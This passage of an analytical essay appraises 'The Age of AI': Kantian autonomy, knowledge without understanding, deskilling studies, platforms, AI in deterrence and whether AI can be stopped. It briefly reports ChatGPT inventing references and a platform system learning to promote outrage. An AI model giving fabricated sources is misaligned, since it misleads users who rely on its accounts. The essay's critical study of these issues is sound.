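It is hard to see what could count in favor of two realities, because any evidence that people could examine would belong to the part the two share. A defender of the second option could say that the dishes lie in that shared part, but would then have to say what lies outside it, and neither program gives any sign of anything there. The network may have drawn distinctions among molecules for which chemists have no words, but that would be a different standpoint on the same molecules, which is the first option. A future AI that designed its own instruments would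 depend less on human measurements, but it would still be measuring the same bacteria.

Rotenberg counters the book's use of Kant with Kant's essay "What Is Enlightenment?" (1784), which gave the Enlightenment its motto, "Have the courage to use your own understanding," and warned against guardians who make other people's judgments for them. One of Kant's examples was a book that understands for its reader, a description that also fits a chatbot well. Rotenberg doubts that Kant would have welcomed a world run by opaque machines, and he accuses Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher of telling people to accept it when an AI refuses them credit or a job interview without explanation.

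Hemphill read the book differently. He reports that the book says societies should decide when people must be told that they are dealing with AI and what powers they then have, and should keep core decisions of government in human hands. Kissinger also shared more of Rotenberg's worry than the review suggests. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that his "deepest concern" was keeping the human mind "self-reliant enough" to be at least AI's equal partner, but admitted that he didn't know how to do it.

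Kant held both that human knowledge has limits and that people should judge for themselves, so the book can use the *Critique* without abandoning his essay on enlightenment. Judging for oneself is harder to defend when an AI is right more often than the person using it and cannot explain its answers. A doctor who overrules such a program is using her own understanding, but some of her patients may die as a result. If she always defers, the program becomes what Kant called a guardian, making her judgments for her. She cannot work out what to do from Kant's motto or from the middle course between deferring and resisting.

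### Knowledge without understanding

In early 2023, the three men restated their claim about knowledge in The Wall Street Journal's *ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution*. They write that Enlightenment science advanced in steps that were each "testable and teachable", so knowledge and understanding grew together. AI systems "start at the other end", with an answer distilled from a mass of text by a process nobody can trace. Complex AI therefore "furthers human knowledge but not human understanding". They suggest that a way of knowing other than reason or faith may emerge and could revive mystical religion. Roger Berkowitz (2023), in *The New Human-Machine World*, took them to mean that knowledge is again becoming "humanly unknowable", as it was when it belonged to God.

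The idea that AI can give people knowledge without understanding is better than talk of two realities. Doctors knew that aspirin worked long before anyone understood how, and explaining that doesn't require a second reality. But the article's best example shows a different problem. Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher asked ChatGPT for six references on Kissinger's views about technology. One title was real but had the wrong date, and the program had invented the others. That list wasn't knowledge, so it is hardly an example of knowledge without understanding. An answer is only an assertion until someone has good grounds to trust it. The gap between knowledge and understanding therefore exists only where people can confirm that an answer is right but can't explain why.

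Elsewhere the article goes further than the book's question about two realities. It says that in quantum theory observation creates reality, so machines, which observe much faster than people, may speed up the creation of reality. This is a mistake, because a measurement in quantum physics is a physical interaction. Ordinary detectors were making such measurements long before language models existed, and a model does not add to them by summarising text.

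The article describes people as "uniquely capable of rendering holistic judgments". This is a weaker basis for human identity than dignity and moral agency, because it is another claim about ability, and a better machine could refute it. In *Genesis* (2024), published a year after Kissinger's death, he, Schmidt and the former Microsoft executive Craig Mundie ask whether people should change themselves to keep up with AI or try to make AI more like people.

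### Whether AI weakens human skill

The 2023 article also makes the testable prediction that people's critical thinking, writing and design skills "may atrophy" as they use their brains less. Kissinger had explained why at the Council on Foreign Relations, where he said that great discoveries came from people who grappled with a problem for years and that AI will tempt people to skip the grappling. The studies so far measure skill, not how people see themselves, so they are relevant to the claim about knowledge but hardly at all to the one about identity.

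The strongest experiment is by Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. They recruited 667 Americans online and gave them fraction problems. Roughly half, chosen at random, could consult GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 11 problems after a short pretest. The researchers then removed it without warning, and everyone solved three more problems alone. People who had had the AI solved 71% of these and the others 77%. (An earlier experiment found a much larger gap, 57% against 74%, but its screening rule removed more of the weaker participants from the group without AI.)

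Most of the harm appeared among the 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for people who had asked for hints and 89% for those who had not used the AI. These people chose how to use it, so differences in diligence may explain some of the gap, and a pretest of three easy problems would not have revealed them. The setup also encouraged laziness, because the researchers had given the AI the solutions in advance and participants earned nothing extra for correct answers. The result may show that people who skip practice don't improve, which is less serious than losing an ability they had.

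Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, saw a similar pattern with logic puzzles. When they made help easier to get, people asked for it more often. Those who asked did worse once the help was gone, while people who put in more effort of their own improved more. But *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which earlier AI use did no detectable harm, and less-educated participants did modestly better afterwards. Its follow-up questions were about the task participants had just finished, so they measured what participants had learned from it more than their ability to do a new one.

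A study in Poland provides evidence from doctors' real work. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced specialists performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after their clinics introduced an AI system for spotting growths. The share in which the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study had no random assignment, and a change in patients or seasons could account for the drop, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026).

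A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after AI use. They measured how often a procedure found at least one growth of five millimetres or more. Experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of procedures before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after it. For less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. After the researchers adjusted for differences between doctors, the less experienced group's last figure was no real improvement on its first. Every doctor went through the phases in the same order, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 procedures or fewer in the last phase. The trial can't exclude a small loss of skill, but its results for experienced doctors count against a loss as large as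 the Polish figures suggest.

Professional Go is the best evidence that AI can improve human thinking. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used a superhuman program to judge more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. Scientific American reported that the quality of play stayed roughly level for 66 years and began to climb after AlphaGo's victories in 2016 and 2017. Players also began to try new moves earlier in their games. A program's scoring will favor players who have memorised a program's moves, and the study has no comparison group of professionals without access to AI. But tournament players compete without a computer, so when an opponent replies unexpectedly they have to find the next move themselves, which people who copied answers to fraction problems never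 had to do. In 2018 Kissinger feared that a machine that plays only to win would change the purpose of Go, and the improvement in play doesn't show whether it has.

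## Network platforms, security and the claim that AI cannot be stopped

Most people with a phone use search engines, maps and social networks that run on machine learning. Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher think the AI in these services already affects what whole societies believe. They then discuss war, where the stakes are higher and the evidence is thinner. In both cases they assume that nobody can stop AI from advancing.

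### How a network platform grows

Schmidt (2022), in *AI, Great Power Competition & National Security*, repeats the book's definition of a network platform as a digital service that is valuable to its users because it brings large numbers of them together, often across national borders. Each new user makes the platform more valuable to the others, which economists call a positive network effect. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Digital Platforms Primer* gives the example of a social media site, which is almost useless if it has only one member.

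Ten people using a messaging service form 45 possible pairs. An eleventh person adds ten more, and the hundredth adds 99. Most of these pairs will never exchange a message, so the service's value doesn't rise as fast as the number of pairs, but each newcomer still has more reason to join than the one before. A rival with better software but no members has little to offer, so a few large platforms tend to win most users.

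Schmidt worries about countries that have no large platforms of their own. If their shops, deliveries and public services come to depend on a foreign platform, its home government could threaten to withdraw it in a crisis. He presents this danger as theoretical. Kissinger told the Council on Foreign Relations that no country will accept another's monopoly in a major technology. He wanted an arrangement that gave each side significant but not dominant capacity, and said that nobody had actively faced the problem before.

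Sutherlin, the *Joint Force Quarterly* reviewer, doubts that moving from paper maps to platforms with algorithms is a big enough change to need another book. But the book's argument about truth depends on the fact that an app picks a route for each driver, and can pick a different one tomorrow, while a paper map shows every driver the same roads.

### What people see and what they take to be true

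Kumar retells an example from the book in which someone searches for gourmet food, later searches for clothing, and the search engine shows her designer brands. She may never learn that her neighbor was shown cheaper ones. This does little harm when people are shopping for clothes, but if news is filtered the same way, two neighbors could end up with different ideas of what happened. Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher conclude, in a passage quoted in Gardels's *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy*, that the individual mind may no longer be the principal "navigator" of reality. They also predict that American and Chinese platforms, built on different values, could divide users into blocs that find it increasingly hard to communicate.

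Schmidt explained at the Council on Foreign Relations that a company wants revenue, which comes from keeping people engaged, and that outrage keeps them engaged. "The system learned how to be outrageous," he said, though that may not have been what anyone wanted. This illustrates Kissinger's 2018 fear of unintended results better than Tay did, because no one had to provoke the system deliberately.

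But changing what a platform shows people may not change what they believe. In a study published in Science in 2023, Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the ranked feeds of thousands of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months around the 2020 American election. The users spent much less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of posts, but their political attitudes and knowledge did not measurably change. Three months is short, and the rest of the country kept the ranked feed, so a slow effect on a whole society remains possible. The results suggest, however, that the book's claim is too strong for individuals.

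Rotenberg, in Issues in Science and Technology, thinks the book is too kind to the platforms. The book describes search as optimized for the user's benefit, but he says search companies also favor advertisers and their own products, and try to keep people on the site. If he is right, the argument about truth becomes more worrying, because the program that chooses what people see is also built to serve the company and its advertisers.

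Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher expect AI to help both those who spread disinformation and those who fight it. They recommend that democracies not protect speech by AI as part of public debate. Rotenberg agrees with the aim but would prefer a rule that lets people tell programs from human speakers. Schmidt told TIME that the book briefly mentions another remedy, which is to record cryptographically where each piece of information came from and then rank the best information at the top. A record of origin shows who published a claim but not whether it is true. Somebody would still have to decide which information is best, and if the platform decides, it gets the power that made Kissinger suspicious of Google.

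*The Age of AI* argues that no single group should control AI, "be it researchers, companies, governments, or civil society organizations", as Gizmodo quotes it. This principle leaves open who prevails when a company and a government disagree. Schmidt admits that American policy is also divided, since Washington wants strong platforms to compete with China while critics in and out of government want to use antitrust law against the same companies.

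### Why AI makes deterrence and arms control harder

Deterrence means preventing an attack by making sure the attacker would suffer for it. If one of two nuclear states could destroy all the other's missiles in a surprise attack, it might be tempted to try, and the other might be tempted to fire first. If both keep some missiles on submarines that would survive an attack, neither gains by starting a war. This works only if each side knows roughly what the other can do, because a retaliatory force can't deter an attacker who doesn't know it exists.

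Arms control needs even more information, because a state that agrees to limit its missiles wants to know that its rival has done the same. Missiles and bombers are big enough for satellites and inspectors to find, and Kissinger told the Council on Foreign Relations that nuclear technology "was large and could be counted".

AI is much harder to count than nuclear weapons. Schmidt points out that people can easily copy a trained system and run it on fairly small machines, and that nobody can yet reliably verify that a country doesn't have one. Even a successful inspection could soon be out of date, because the system can change. States also have a reason to hide what they have, as the three men argued in 2019. Kissinger added in 2021 that warning a rival about a danger might teach the rival about something it had not yet developed. According to Gizmodo, he also said that a state can't simply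 "put on the table" its military AI as it can its nuclear weapons.

Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher also argue that a state may not know how powerful its own AI weapon is or what it will do. A state that can't predict its weapon can't make precise threats or reliable promises about it. It also can't count on an enemy's program to interpret a signal correctly. An admiral who turns her ships around to show restraint expects the enemy officer to recognise the gesture, but a targeting program might detect only that the ships are now easier to hit.

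AI's speed makes these security risks worse. Kissinger told TIME that if an attack may come faster than people can analyse it, a state has an incentive to automate its response, even though the machine may respond in ways its owners would not choose. He compared this to 1914, when the European powers had planned their mobilisations so tightly that they could not stop them once begun. In 2023 he told CBS that AI's speed would make it "problematical in crisis situations" (Fortune, 2023).

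The evidence for these dangers is uneven. Schmidt cites NotPetya, malware that Russia released in 2017 and that caused billions of dollars of damage worldwide. NotPetya was basic automated malware, so it shows that a weapon can escape its owner's control without any AI. He also warns that AI might find submarines and mobile missiles that are now hard to locate, which would threaten the forces that make retaliation possible. A program that could find submarines would be just as destabilising even if people fully understood how it worked. Schmidt acknowledges that some of the nuclear concerns are "largely theoretical for now".

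The contrast with nuclear weapons is also somewhat overstated. In the late 1950s many American officials believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in missiles, and it took spy satellites to show that it was not. Missiles became countable partly because people developed ways to count them, and it may be possible to develop similar methods for the most powerful AI. Schmidt notes that creating a sophisticated system takes substantial computing power, and large data centers are hard to hide. Limits on training such systems might therefore be easier to check than limits on using them, though neither kind of check would reveal what a trained system can do.

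### Human control and the aircraft carrier

*Machines Don't Blink* (Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher, 2021) is Newsweek's excerpt from the book, and its introduction says the three conclude that humans remain essential in war. Gardels quotes their detailed proposals, which include regular talks between rival leaders and a review of the systems that protect nuclear command from cyberattack. They want adversaries to agree on ways to give leaders as much time as possible in a crisis. Defenses will have to be automatic, they write, but "human beings must bear final responsibility" for whether a state uses advanced weapons.

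A person can be responsible for a decision without fully controlling it. An officer who has twenty seconds to approve a counterattack that a program recommends, for example, can do little except trust the program or refuse. The proposal to lengthen decision time is therefore the more important one. It is also harder to carry out, because a state that slows down alone may lose its weapons before it decides. At the end of 2021 Schmidt said that the major powers were not discussing the problem at all.

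At the same event, he gave his best-known example, in which a computer correctly calculates that winning a war requires letting the enemy sink an aircraft carrier, which would kill about 5,000 people. He said a human would "almost certainly not" make that decision, but the computer "absolutely" would.

Human commanders have also been willing to sacrifice ships, so that willingness can't be what distinguishes them from the computer in Schmidt's example. At the Battle of Leyte Gulf in 1944, the Japanese navy used Admiral Ozawa's carriers as bait to draw the American fleet away. It expected to lose them, and the Americans sank all four. The sacrifice was smaller than the one Schmidt imagined, because the carriers had few planes left.

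A better reading is that the computer counts only what its designers programmed it to count. If they programmed it to win, the 5,000 sailors matter only as far as they help it win. A human commander may reach the same decision, but she can also ask whether the victory is worth their lives, or whether to offer a truce. The designers could program the computer to count lives as well, but they would then have to specify how many lives a victory is worth, which few governments would want to put in writing. Rotenberg noticed that the book is inconsistent on this point. Early on it suggests that commanders might defer to an AI that would sacrifice some citizens to save more, but later it takes a more careful position.

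### The case that AI cannot be stopped

In The Atlantic in 2019, the three men called the AI revolution "unstoppable". The book defends the claim mainly by pointing to rivalry between countries. If the United States and its allies stopped work on military AI, they write, the result would be "a less balanced world", in which countries that care less about democratic accountability developed the strongest weapons. In their view, nobody can uninvent AI, and those who try to halt it will only cede the future to people with more courage. Countries also face pressure from within, because a hospital or an army that refuses a program better than its own staff may come to look negligent.

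The last point is nearly certain, but it does little to show that AI cannot be stopped, because knowing how to build something doesn't compel anyone to build it. Nerve gas can't be uninvented either, but almost every state has agreed not to make it. An agreement on AI would be much harder to reach because AI is more useful.

A country that stopped developing AI alone could fall behind its rivals, but that doesn't mean rivals can't agree to stop together. Kissinger had helped negotiate limits on missiles with the Soviet Union. The Age of AI calls for "a systematic nonproliferation effort", backed by the threat of force, to keep dangerous AI from those who would misuse it, which makes sense only if governments can stop at least some people.

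The point about negligence concerns programs that already exist. A doctor may be at fault if she ignores a program that detects tumors better than she does, but no one is at fault for failing to use one that hasn't been built. So the argument gives people a reason to use good AI, but much less reason to keep developing it.

### What the critics say about inevitability

Rotenberg accuses the book of technological determinism, the belief that technology follows its own path and society has to adapt. He thinks that calling an outcome inevitable is a way to avoid arguing for it. He also points out that the book makes AI's opacity seem inevitable, since it says that machine learning will drive AI for the foreseeable future and that people will therefore "remain unaware of what it is learning". Against these claims of inevitability, he cites the AI principles that the OECD, a group of mostly rich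 democracies, adopted in 2019, and a UNESCO recommendation from 2021. Both try to guide AI rather than halt it, so they are better evidence that governments want a say in what kind of AI they get than that anyone could stop it.

Meredith Whittaker, then faculty director of the AI Now Institute, and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman went further in The American Prospect, writing that "AI is not inevitable" and pointing to campaigns to ban facial recognition and the surveillance of workers. They argue that the book calls AI inevitable because large technology firms need the public to believe it. If AI is unstoppable and vital to national security, governments will hesitate to regulate the firms or break them up, and will pay them instead. They read the book as a companion to the report of Schmidt's security commission.

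Whittaker and Suchman also note that most of the book's examples come from Google or companies it owns, including AlphaZero, Google Translate and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Microsoft and Facebook appear mainly in connection with failures. The imbalance is real, although halicin and GPT-3, two of the most important examples, came from elsewhere. Whittaker and Suchman find little in the book on racial and gender bias or on the workers who keep AI running, and nothing on AI's harm to the climate. Rotenberg finds that the book does discuss bias but plays it down by observing that devices without AI can be biased too.

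Schmidt's financial interest is a good reason to examine closely the claim that AI cannot be stopped, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. The critics' more useful argument is that recent progress came mostly from data and computing power that a handful of companies control. If so, a government that wanted to slow AI would need to restrain only those companies, which makes AI's advance look much more like a choice. The government would still have to worry about companies in other countries, so the argument from rivalry remains.

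Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher qualify their claim. Huttenlocher repeated to Newsweek that AI's destination, unlike its rise, is still open, and said that people should guide it. This answers the charge of fatalism, but it fits badly with the argument from rivalry. Suppose the United States tests every military program for an extra year. This would guide AI without stopping it, but a rival that skips the tests would still gain a year. If competition makes it impossible to stop AI, it should also make AI hard to steer. And if rivals can agree on a slower and safer course, it is not obvious why they could never agree to stop some kinds of AI.

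### What has happened since 2021

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Schmidt had proposed almost the same thing in 2022, suggesting that Washington restate its own policy and seek the same commitment from others. The Biden-Xi statement includes no means of verification and doesn't cover other weapons, so it doesn't solve the problem of counting AI. Two days after it, Schmidt was still calling for cooperation on AI modelled on Cold War nuclear agreements, according to Russia Matters.

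In 2025 Schmidt published *Superintelligence Strategy* with the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper argues that states can deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the attempt, for instance through cyberattacks on data centers. This requires a state to see what its rival is building, which *The Age of AI* had described as difficult. It also assumes that a determined government can halt a rival's most advanced project, at least for a while.

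The United States had already tried to slow a rival by less drastic means. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. Nvidia, the leading designer of such chips, then made weaker versions it could legally sell there, and in October 2023 the department tightened the rules to cover those too. The controls are based on the idea that a government can slow AI by limiting computing power, which fits Whittaker and Suchman's point about resources. But Washington aimed them at a competitor and did not limit what American companies could build, so they also follow the book's logic of rivalry.

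In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter in which it asked all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. Thousands signed it, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, but none of the leading laboratories agreed to a pause, as the book's argument from rivalry predicts. Schmidt opposed a pause and told the Australian Financial Review that it would simply benefit China. The institute also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not act, but no government tried, so the letter's failure doesn't show that an enforced halt would be impossible.
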